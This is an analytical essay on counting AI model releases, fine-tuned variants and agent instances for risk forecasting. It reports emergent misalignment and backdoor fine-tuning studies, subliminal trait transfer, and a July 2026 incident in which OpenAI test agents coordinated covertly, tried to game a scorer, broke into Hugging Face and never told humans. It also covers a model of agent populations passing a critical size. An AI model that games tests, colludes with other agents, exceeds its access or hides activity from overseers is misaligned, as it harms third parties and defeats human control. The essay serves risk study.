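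Epoch AI also found at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations in training, of which only 156 were notable. It lists 33 that used at least 10^25, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk.

### Few trials, and no two alike

Counting by release leaves very few trials. One failure in six independent trials is consistent with a true failure rate from under 1% to over 60%. Pooling releases from many developers would narrow that range, but it would mean treating a small speech model and a flagship coding agent as the same kind of trial.

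Even successive versions of one model can fail in different ways. OpenAI's January 2025 update gave GPT-4o more recent knowledge and better understanding of images, the March update improved its coding, and the April update changed how it used feedback and memory. The updates were also not independent, because each built on earlier ones. After rolling back the April update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. If it did so, later releases were screened more strictly because an earlier one had failed, and the old failure rate may be too high for them.

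A count by release also leaves out how widely people use a model and what they use it for. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 each count as one release, although GPT-4o was available to everyone who used ChatGPT and GPT-4.5 was at first open only to subscribers on the most expensive plan for individuals.

### Scale as exposure

Someone who counts each release as one introduction can reply that scale should count as exposure, not as extra trials. Ecologists treat propagule pressure this way when they count each bird introduction once and treat the number of birds released as a factor in its odds of success.

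For a model, exposure could be measured in user-days, one person using the model on one day. Suppose again that a release has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous flaw, and that each user-day with a flawed model has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm. After E user-days, the chance that the release has caused any serious harm is:

0.1 × (1 − e^(−E/1,000,000))

This chance is about 0.1% after 10,000 user-days, 6.3% after a million and 10% after a hundred million. Counting releases alone misses this hundredfold difference between little-used and widely used models. Beyond a few million user-days, however, the chance levels off, as it did when one flawed model reached more environments. ChatGPT would have passed that point within a day, so for the largest products, exposure matters mainly for forecasting how many people are harmed.

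Exposure also depends on how long people keep using a release. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports a six-week half-life for models, based on data from the web-hosting company Vercel. If use halves every six weeks from launch, half of a model's total exposure comes in its first six weeks, and only about 5% of its initial use remains after six months. Vercel's customers are software developers, who may switch models faster than other people. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for 21 months, though as a series of different versions.

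With this method, the outcome can affect the exposure, a weakness Moulton and Cropper also saw in the bird records. OpenAI chose HH partly because people came back to it more often, and they may have done so because it flattered them. A flaw that brings users back increases its own exposure. The rollback then reduced exposure by cutting the faulty version's life to a few days. A forecaster who compared total user-days across releases could find that the withdrawn ones had the least exposure and conclude that heavy use makes a model safer. Measuring exposure only until a problem appears would avoid that mistake, but it requires daily usage figures for each version, and OpenAI's 500 million is a weekly figure for all of ChatGPT.

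A total number of user-days also doesn't distinguish between kinds of use. OpenAI said after the rollback that people relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that such use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. A sycophantic answer is more dangerous to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication than to someone choosing a name for a spreadsheet, but a day of use by either person adds one user-day to the total.

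## Counting fine-tuned variants: open-weight model families

A list of a developer's own releases leaves out the fine-tuned variants that other people make from its published weights. Many of these variants are on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, where a model's page can name the model it came from. Researchers can follow these links to trace whole lineages.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

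In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped the lineages of all 1.86 million models then public on the site. They downloaded each model's metadata, a short structured record of its licence, languages, task and parent. About two-thirds of the models also had model cards, or documentation pages, which they collected too.

The links between models record three kinds of derivation besides fine-tuned variants, or fine-tunes. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the parent's weights stay fixed. A quantization stores the parent's weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. A merge combines the weights of two or more models.

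One of the smaller trees started from IBM's Granite 3.1 and had 147 models over five generations. The base model had 18 direct children, of which 13 were quantizations and 5 were fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes had children.

Most trees are broad rather than deep, although a few lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations. Laufer and colleagues recorded 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tune, leaving out merges. The parent was itself a fine-tune in only 40,922 of them, or about 21%. The same links contain about 120 million pairs of siblings, an average of about 1,250 siblings for each fine-tune. A few very popular parents produce most of these pairs, since a model with 500 fine-tunes produces 124,750 pairs.

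To study inheritance, Laufer and colleagues treated a model's metadata as its DNA. They measured the similarity of two models' metadata by comparing the terms in each, giving less weight to terms common across the site. Models in the same family had much more similar metadata than random pairs of models.

Laufer and colleagues found that sibling models differ less from each other than from their parent, because children tend to change in the same direction. If each child had a few random changes of its own, siblings would differ more from each other than from the parent. Children list fewer languages than their parent, drift towards English only, and have model cards about half as long as their parent's. The task changed in 23% of cases and the licence in 15%, usually to a more permissive one and sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms.

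All of these traits are labels, and changing a model's licence doesn't change its answers, so the study can't show whether siblings also misbehave alike. It does suggest that people retrain models for similar purposes and with similar tools, which would mean the effects of fine-tuning are not fully independent. The trees also miss some relationships. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion parameters (weights) count as separate families because neither model's page lists the other as its parent.

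### Three million models, few of them in use

Hugging Face had more than three million public models by December 2026, including over 170,000 derived from Alibaba's Qwen models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's autumn report. The summer report, which Constellation Research quotes, listed 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's models. People were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day.

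Alibaba's own figures are higher. The company told Fortune (2026) that it had published more than 460 Qwen models and that others had made over 300,000 derivatives from them. If one derivative caused a serious incident, the rate would be about 0.0006% of the derivatives on Hugging Face, or 0.0003% by Alibaba's count.

Few of these models get much use. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* reports that about 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) traces the same figures to Hugging Face's summer report. The site had 2.96 million models at the time, so the heavily used 1.5% is about 44,000 models. If every serious incident involved one of those, a rate based on all 2.96 million would be 67 times too low for a heavily used model.

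Downloads are a poor measure of use, however. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, points out that they count requests for files. A company whose servers fetch a model at every restart can produce thousands of downloads, while another company can download a model once and serve a million customers. In Friedman's July 2026 sample of the 3,000 most popular models, the most downloaded was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with 255 million. It turns sentences into lists of numbers for search engines to compare, and can't hold a conversation or act as an agent. A denominator weighted by downloads would therefore consist largely of models that could not cause most of the harms a forecaster has in mind.

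Researchers using data from the same website choose very different denominators. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 851,000 models using data up to August 2025, less than half the number that Laufer and colleagues counted at about the same time. *The ATOM Report* (2026) follows only about 1,500 mainline open models.

### When a variant counts as new

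Several kinds of entry, including quantizations, can be excluded from the count before anyone looks at behaviour. A quantization involves no further training, so it is closer to a copy of its parent than to a variant. Excluding quantizations would reduce the count of Granite 3.1's direct children from 18 to 5. But lower precision can change a model's answers, and theCUBE Research advises companies to test quantized versions separately. A quantization that fails such a test in a way its parent doesn't should be put back in the count.

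The count should also exclude variants that nobody runs, because they resemble imported animals that never left their cages. This matters more as uploading becomes automatic. According to 凤凰网, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face in September 2026, though repositories include datasets and apps as well as models.

Public counts include too many idle variants, but they also miss private ones that are in use. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own discharge letters, for example, has good reason not to publish the result, so its variant runs every day without appearing on Hugging Face. Nobody knows how many such variants there are.

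The remaining variants are those that people have both retrained and put to use. If all of them count as new introductions, an hour of training on a company's writing style is enough to create one. A forecaster might prefer to require a minimum amount of change, as European Union regulators have done.

### The one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting how it was made. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original (European Commission, *General FAQ*). Slaughter and May, a law firm, notes that if the modifier can't know or estimate how much the original used, the guidelines set the threshold at one-third of 10^25 arithmetic operations for a model that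 poses systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 for other models.

Engineers often estimate training compute as six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word. Take a model with 32 billion parameters that its developer trained on 18 trillion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations

One-third of that is about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. If the hospital fine-tunes this model on 100,000 discharge letters of 1,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in all, the training takes about 1.9 × 10^19 operations. The hospital would need about 60,000 times as much training to become the provider of a new model.

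The Commission intended a high bar, and by this rule almost none of the 170,000 Qwen derivatives would be new models. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further training by the original provider never creates a new model, however much compute it uses. OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update would therefore not count as a new model, although it is clearly a separate trial in a count of releases.

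The rule is reasonable for assigning paperwork, since a hospital that makes a small change shouldn't have to document someone else's entire model. It would be a poor rule for counting introductions, because the amount of compute used to change a model is a weak indicator of how much its behaviour changed.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, showed that a small amount of fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behavior. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to coding requests with insecure code and doesn't disclose the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another model to score the answers. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some that said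 AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had requested it for a computer security class, so the code itself was evidently not the cause. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples in which an assistant quietly harms the person it is helping.

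If each example was about 500 tokens long, the training set held three million tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model above, that would be one two-millionth of the Commission's threshold.

The result varied widely with the base model. Trained on the same data, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, gave misaligned answers about 5% of the time, and GPT-4o mini almost never did. GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time, according to the version of the study that *Nature* published in 2026. These rates don't measure how often the models would give misaligned answers in ordinary use, because Betley and colleagues selected the questions.

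Other researchers have since produced the effect with different data. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments by Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), who trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. They got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and saw the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters. In one case, training a rank-1 adapter, about the smallest possible, was enough to produce the effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored a misaligned model's good behaviour.

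These experiments are a strong reason to count variants separately. The fine-tuned model failed a test that its parent passed, so a forecaster who treated the two as one trial would have to record a single result for models that behave very differently. Even when a variant passes a test, it may not be clear how to score it. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved about half the time when the prompt contained a trigger word, and less than 0.1% of the time otherwise. A tester who didn't know the word would almost certainly record that variant as harmless.

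But the parent model still matters. The same 6,000 examples had about ten times as much effect on GPT-4.1 as on the Qwen model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow fine-tuning harms alignment more on some questions than on others. They could partly predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answers would be from the original model's internal activity as it read each question. So a variant can inherit a weakness that shows only after further training. If two companies fine-tune the same base model on careless data, their variants may fail on the same questions.

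### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A second experiment links the members of a lineage more directly. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, then had it write thousands of lists of numbers. They discarded any response containing anything but numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

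Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. In this version, the teacher had become misaligned through training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The students still gave misaligned answers to open questions almost 10% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model and less than 1% for students of harmless teachers.

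The traits passed reliably from teacher to student only when both had the same base model. For instance, number lists from GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably affect Qwen2.5. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could influence each other, which Cloud and colleagues attribute to their shared initial weights.

A little algebra shows why the starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical weights, and training then shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs change by about JΔ, where the matrix J measures how sensitive each output is to each weight. The student then takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, which moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this direction with Δ is ΔᵀJᵀJΔ, which equals the squared length of JΔ and so can't be negative. Whatever the inputs are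 about, the student therefore moves towards the teacher or stays where it is. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, and the product can be positive or negative.

Subliminal learning means that variants are not strictly independent, because one variant's failure can make another's more likely. Suppose someone fine-tunes a Qwen model badly, uses it to generate practice exercises and publishes them. A company that trains its own Qwen variant on the exercises may pick up the fault, even if it checks every line, but a company that trains a Llama model on them probably won't. The two Qwen variants should therefore count as one introduction.

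The link exists only if one model trains on another's output. Two hospitals that fine-tune the same base model on their own letters don't influence each other's models this way. The experiment's support for counting lineages is strongest where developers share machine-written training data, and much weaker elsewhere.

The effect may also depend on the method of fine-tuning. Schrodi and colleagues reproduced it in Google's Gemma-3-4B, but *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, the most common way of training an adapter. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains the GPT results. LoRA is unlikely to explain every case, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all the weights of small networks for recognising handwritten digits. If the LoRA explanation is right for language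 models, whether two variants of one base are linked could depend on how their makers trained them.

### Subspecies and related species

Biologists sometimes have to count below the level of the species. The common reed is native to North America, but during the twentieth century it began to take over marshes there. In 2002 the biologist Kristin Saltonstall compared DNA from living reeds with DNA from old museum specimens and traced the spread to a strain from Eurasia. Botanists now class the native reeds as a separate subspecies. Counting by species would have missed the introduction, since the reed was already there. A badly fine-tuned variant is as easy to overlook if an incident report names only its base model.

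Other studies risk counting too finely. In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein described a researcher who compares two traits across forty species without noticing that the species fall into two groups of twenty close relatives. Each group inherited its traits from a single ancestor, so the forty species provide little more evidence than two would. Felsenstein proposed analysing the differences between relatives, which evolved after they split, instead of the traits themselves.

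The same remedy works for model families. Suppose 30 of 100 fine-tunes give dangerous medical advice. If their common parent doesn't, the fault arose during fine-tuning and had 100 chances to do so. If the parent gives the same advice, the fine-tunes inherited the fault, and the 30 failures are evidence of one fault in one lineage. The 70 safe variants then show how often fine-tuning happens to remove it. This comparison requires testing both the parent and the fine-tunes, but incident reports rarely include both tests.

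### Grouping variants by lineage

A forecaster can account for both variants and lineages by treating each variant as one trial and recording which lineage it belongs to. Statisticians handle this kind of data the same way and call the method clustering.

Suppose one base model in five has a hidden weakness. Each variant of a weak base model has an independent 5% chance of serious misbehaviour, and variants of other base models have none, so the average chance is 1% per variant. The outcome for 100 variants then depends on how many base models they come from.

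| 100 variants from | Expected failures | Chance of at least one | Effective number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 lineage | 1 | 20% | 20 |
| 10 lineages, 10 variants each | 1 | 57% | 73 |
| 100 lineages, 1 variant each | 1 | 63% | 100 |

In the first row, the single base model has an 80% chance of being sound, and if it is sound, none of its variants can fail. In the last row, every variant has its own base model, so the outcomes are independent and the usual formula, 1 − 0.99^100, applies. The effective number of trials is lower when variants share a base, so a tester who can examine 100 variants learns more about variants in general by taking ten from each of ten lineages than by taking all 100 from Qwen.

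The correlation ρ between outcomes for two variants of the same base is only about 0.04 in this example, but it has a large effect in families as big as those on Hugging Face. The average fine-tune in Laufer and colleagues' data had about 1,250 siblings. If ρ were 0.04 among siblings, the 191,072 fine-tunes would be equivalent to about 3,700 independent trials. If it were 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 300. Nobody has measured ρ for serious harms among real variants, so these figures only show how much the number of independent trials depends on it.

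Grouping variants by base model also helps to measure exposure. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an article written by an AI system, credits each download of a language model to the base model it derives from. On this count, 38% of Qwen's downloads in September 2026 were of copies and variants on other people's accounts, compared with 70% for Mistral. Counting only a developer's own uploads would miss these downloads.

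Merges don't fit this scheme, because a merged model has parents in two or more lineages. Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their analysis of inheritance because merging was rare in 2025, but they warn that if it becomes popular, nearly all the models on Hugging Face could end up connected in one family. Counting lineages would then give a single trial, and a forecaster would need to record how much of each ancestor a model contains.

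## Counting agent instances: the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026

A model does nothing until someone runs it, so the most literal way to count AI introductions is to count running copies, or instances. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agent instances at once, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Outside investigators later traced what individual agents had done, so the incident is an unusually good test of whether each instance behaves like a separate trial.

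### How isolated agents came to act together

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. Its test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a target program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI ran the agents without some of the safeguards in its products to see the models' full abilities. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

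*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the incident from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

All the agents downloaded software packages from the same server. On 8 July, agents that were stuck on their tasks began leaving notes for each other on it. The main message board started that evening, and three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

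Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete using the specified flaw. They worked together on ways to fool the program that scored the test. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, mostly to look for information about how the scoring worked. OpenAI's technical report says they ran code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible.

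About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of an internal research model. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and did not intend to release it. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the attack the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models.

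### One attack, several failure rates

OpenAI has not published the number of agents it launched. If "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 100,000, the rates are as follows.

| Unit | Trials | Took part in the attack | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent launched | 20,000 to 100,000 | about 700 | 0.7% to 3.5% |
| Agent that used the message board | about 1,200 | about 700 | 58% |
| Agent already active on the board | 533 | over 480 | over 90% |
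| Model tested | at least 2 | 2 | up to 100% |
| Deployment environment | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Incident | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The 58% is a share of all the agents that used the board, including those that had stopped before the attack began. Wijk and colleagues looked separately at the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours when it began. Over 90% of them joined the attack. That leaves at most about 220 attackers among the other 670 or so agents, so an agent's chance of joining depended heavily on when it was running.

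The rate per model is uncertain because OpenAI tested several models and has not said how many. If it tested five, the rate is 40%. The two known models also behaved differently. A search for transcripts that mentioned the board found 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from Sol. If 95% of the 700 attackers ran on the internal model, about 62% of its copies on the board joined the attack, compared with about 29% of Sol's. Different weights may explain the gap, but the agents may also have had different tasks or run times.

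A count of public releases would include Sol, which accounted for only about 35 of the 700 attackers, but not the internal model. Someone using that count could easily blame the wrong model or leave out the attack. OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model and that its own researchers could no longer use it, so no one can now rerun it to see how often it would do the same thing.

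The table treats OpenAI's research systems as one environment because all the agents belonged to one organisation and shared one package server. In late June, agents working on the same test gained administrator access to the server, and on 4 July their heavy traffic crashed it. OpenAI then rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. If a change of safeguards starts a new trial, there were two trials. Agents gained administrator access in both, a rate of 100%, but broke into Hugging Face's production systems only in the second, a rate of 50%.

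The rate per incident is 100% by definition, because a test that goes well never becomes an incident. A useful denominator would be the number of comparable tests that AI companies have run, but nobody has published that number.

### Why the agents were not separate trials

The highest rate per launched agent in the table is 3.5%. If each of the 533 agents active on the board had independently had that chance of attacking Hugging Face, about 19 would have joined the attack, but more than 480 did.

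Before they exchanged any messages, most of the agents already ran on the same weights, which had been shaped by similar behaviour in training. According to OpenAI, agents first left notes for each other on the package server in May, during training runs. The internal model was trained while that earlier message board existed, and its training sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels. OpenAI erased the messages when it switched to a fresh server on 6 July, but the model retained what it had learned. Agents were leaving notes on the new server within a day of the tests resuming.

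The agents also faced the same unsolved tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Hard inputs make failures occur together in Eckhardt and Lee's model too, but here difficulty also led agents that couldn't finish their own work to look for another way to pass.

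Many of the agents also shared a mistake. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the hidden data. Much of the agents' later activity, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get past this check, which Wijk and colleagues understand OpenAI did not run.

Messages then linked the agents directly. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and another reproduced it. The share of agents on the board that had joined the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was outside its task, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents also assigned work to others. In a random sample of 30, nine had assignments that traced back to a single coordinator.

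Messages could also make a failure less likely. One agent tried a risky experiment on its own system and stopped responding. Within about ten minutes, others were warning everyone not to repeat it. The agents' outcomes were again not independent, but here one agent's failure protected the others.

Agents that started later could use what earlier ones had left behind. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and those that found the board during the attack joined very quickly. The coordinator in the random sample arrived about ten hours after the board began. It had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget, and the founder gave it a file of notes. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material from the earlier activity in the server's storage and used it to regain administrator access.

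At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs. All eleven agents that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that morning. Counting these as hundreds of independent shutdowns would greatly overstate the evidence they provide about how long such agents last.

All this limits what the rate per agent can predict. At a rate of 2%, a forecaster would expect 600 attackers each time OpenAI launched 30,000 agents. More plausibly, most such launches would produce none and a few would produce hundreds.

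### Copies that declined

But the agents were not interchangeable. Wijk and colleagues describe one that found another agent's uploads to Hugging Face, identified them as malicious and decided not to take part. A second agent obtained a credential that would have let it restart or delete some of Hugging Face's machines. It decided against doing either on ethical grounds, but continued with the rest of the attack. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the third agent dropped the plan.

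So agents with identical weights could behave differently, as in the repeated benchmark runs. Apart from the randomness in how a model writes, the agents had different tasks, had read different messages and had very different amounts of time. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board when allowed to reason for longer. An agent that runs for days has more chances to go wrong than one that finishes in an hour, but each counts as one instance.

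A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none that did. If the 1,300 transcripts were independent trials, the 3/n rule would put the chance that such an agent raises the alarm below about 0.2%. But most of the agents had read the same board and run on the same model, so the true upper limit is much higher. The search was also done by AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and the investigators warn that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about.

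### For and against counting instances

The best reason to count instances is that one agent has to act first, and each additional copy adds another chance that one will. Suppose each agent has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of starting a message board before it has heard from any other agent. The chance that at least one does so is about 1% with 100 agents and about 95% with 30,000. In July, the agents started two boards about five hours apart, and the founder of the second did not know about the first.

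Once a board exists, the calculation changes because whether an agent joins depends on what the others have posted. A forecast could count instances to estimate the chance that coordination begins, and connected groups to estimate what happens afterwards. The one-in-10,000 chance also applies only to a particular model in a particular setting. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's products.

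A rate per instance is also easy to dilute. If OpenAI had launched another 30,000 agents on easy tasks, the share of agents that attacked would have fallen, perhaps by half, with no change in the number of attackers or the harm.

It also isn't always clear what counts as one instance. During the test, some agents' systems restarted and returned them to an earlier state, and one agent then found messages on the board that it didn't remember writing. It could count as one agent that lost some of its memory or as two that started from the same point. Scripts could also keep posting after the agents that wrote them appeared to have stopped. Some agents accidentally posted under another agent's name, so counting names would have been unreliable too.

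Good records can settle most of these cases. The investigators identified the agent responsible, or the likely one, for 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages. But they needed full transcripts from inside OpenAI and about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. Very few AI incidents will be investigated this thoroughly, and for the others the number of instances will be a guess.

### A model in which numbers matter

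Counting agents could still be essential because a large group might sustain itself where a small group of the same agents could not. Crawley and Tanaka published a mathematical model of this possibility in October 2026. It treats the number of agents as the size of one population rather than a number of trials.

Crawley and Tanaka's unit is an active AI system, including any subagents, that can help add more systems to the population. A copy of the weights on a stolen disk does not count until it is running and able to help. An agent that was already running elsewhere counts if it joins in, and they give the Hugging Face incident as an example of this recruitment. By their definition, an agent that merely read the message board would not be a unit. Nobody has counted how many of the 1,200 agents helped bring in others.

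In the simplest version of the model, each agent works alone. Let N be the number of agents and τ the time that one attempt to add more takes. An attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ new agents on average. Over the same period, a fraction μ of the existing agents stop. The population then changes at this rate:

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller, regardless of how many agents it starts with. Suppose that each success adds half an agent on average (κ = 0.5) and that 10% of agents stop in each period (μ = 0.1). The threshold is then q = 20%. If q is 10%, the population shrinks by about 5% per period, whether it starts with 16 agents or 16,000.

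In the second version, all N agents work together on one attempt. It succeeds with probability p(N), which rises with the size of the group, and a success adds κN agents:

τ dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ)

To work out p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through possible sequences of actions. If each further step multiplies the number of sequences by B, then a group that does N/N₀ times as much work as a group of size N₀ can search ln(N/N₀)/ln B steps deeper. They assume that each extra step multiplies the remaining chance of failure by the same factor, e^(−r), and that useful work is proportional to the number of agents. If the group of N₀ succeeds with probability p₀, this gives:

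p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β), where β = r/ln B

The number β measures how much the agents gain from collaboration. Each doubling of the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β). The population stops shrinking and begins to grow when p(N) reaches μ/κ, which happens at a critical size:

N_crit = N₀ × ((1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

In the worked example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10% of the time. They would need to succeed 20% of the time to replace their losses, so the group declines. With β = 0.035, doubling the group to 32 would lower the failure rate only from 90% to 87.8%, but the rate would keep falling as the group grew. It would reach 80% at the critical size of 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. This is a strong Allee effect, because a group below that size declines and a larger one grows, even though no single agent has become more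 capable.

How the agents are grouped therefore matters as much as how many there are. With the same figures, a thousand isolated groups of 16 agents would all decline. If those 16,000 agents could pool their work, the combined group would succeed about 29% of the time and grow. A record of only the number of instances would be identical in both cases. OpenAI had intended to run tens of thousands of agents in isolation, but the package server connected some of them.

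### How far to trust the threshold

The figure of 463 is an illustration, and it changes greatly with small changes to the inputs. If the agents needed to succeed 25% of the time rather than 20%, the critical size would be about 2,900. To see what values of β were realistic, Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of exploiting known software flaws, β was between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With those values and everything else in the example unchanged, the critical size would range from about 1,780 down to 88.

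Each of these fits uses only three data points, and Crawley and Tanaka warn that many other curves would fit equally well and give very different predictions for large groups. The tests also didn't require the agents to add new agents to a population. No one has measured a critical size for real AI agents or shown that one exists. So although 1,200 agents used the message board, which is more than 463, we can't tell from that number whether they had passed a threshold.

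Which group sizes grow depends on how well large groups work together. If useful work grows more slowly than the group, in proportion to N^0.72, the critical size in the example rises to about 1,714. If a bottleneck makes useful work level off at around 1,500 agents, the critical size is about 550, but a group of any size would decline if β were below about 0.026. If agents beyond 1,500 get in each other's way, only groups of between about 761 and 2,610 grow. The July agents did get in each other's way by duplicating work and overwriting shared files, and the board's main listing became so long that some set up separate inboxes.

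The assumption that a successful attempt adds agents in proportion to the size of the group is more doubtful. It makes sense if a break-in lets every agent start new copies. But suppose the break-in gives the group access to one machine with room for only eight more agents. In the example, where 10% of agents stop in each period, a group of 463 would then gain an average of 1.6 agents per period and lose about 46. There would be no takeoff, because a bigger group would lose more agents and gain hardly any more.

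The model also assumes that each agent's risk of being shut down stays the same as the population grows. Larger groups may be easier to notice, since the volume of agents' traffic on 4 July crashed the package server and led OpenAI to investigate. However, a bigger group attacked Hugging Face a week later, and OpenAI did not notice it until 19 July.

Finally, the equation tracks the average population, which can be misleading when all the agents succeed or fail together. For example, a group might be at exactly the critical size, again with κ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1. The joint attempt succeeds in one period out of five on average, and the group then grows by 40%. In the other four periods it shrinks by 10%. The average change is zero, but after one success and four failures the group is at 1.4 × 0.9^4, or about 92% of its original size. Most groups at the threshold would therefore shrink, while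 a few would grow enough to keep the average constant. A mass shutdown like that of 12 July could also suddenly push a growing group back below the critical size.

These weaknesses make the model a poor guide to when a takeoff would happen, but the concern it raises about testing doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The largest group in OpenAI's published cybersecurity results has 16 agents, while the company has run about 10,000 at once. If collaboration helps at all, a safe result for 16 agents can't simply be extrapolated in proportion to group size. Crawley and Tanaka propose that companies enlarge groups gradually in controlled conditions, measure how the agents' abilities change with group size, and repeat the tests for each new generation of models.

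### If strategies are what spread

The message board's population grew quickly, but OpenAI had launched every agent on it. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) points out that the official reports don't suggest that the agents copied themselves. In Chassang's view, what multiplied was closer to a meme, the biologist Richard Dawkins's term for an idea that passes from one mind to another. Agents with visible successes persuaded others to adopt their approach.

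If so, the thing introduced is a strategy, and the agents are the habitat it spreads through. An experiment by Chassang shows how counting agents can miss such a change, although it does not model the incident. In the simulation, AI farmers follow written principles, trade crops to make beer, and choose how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Farms that die go to the farmers that invested the most, so the number of farms never changes. When all the farmers began with a simple rule to share with humans, selfish principles soon took over, but the number of agents was the same at the end as at the beginning.

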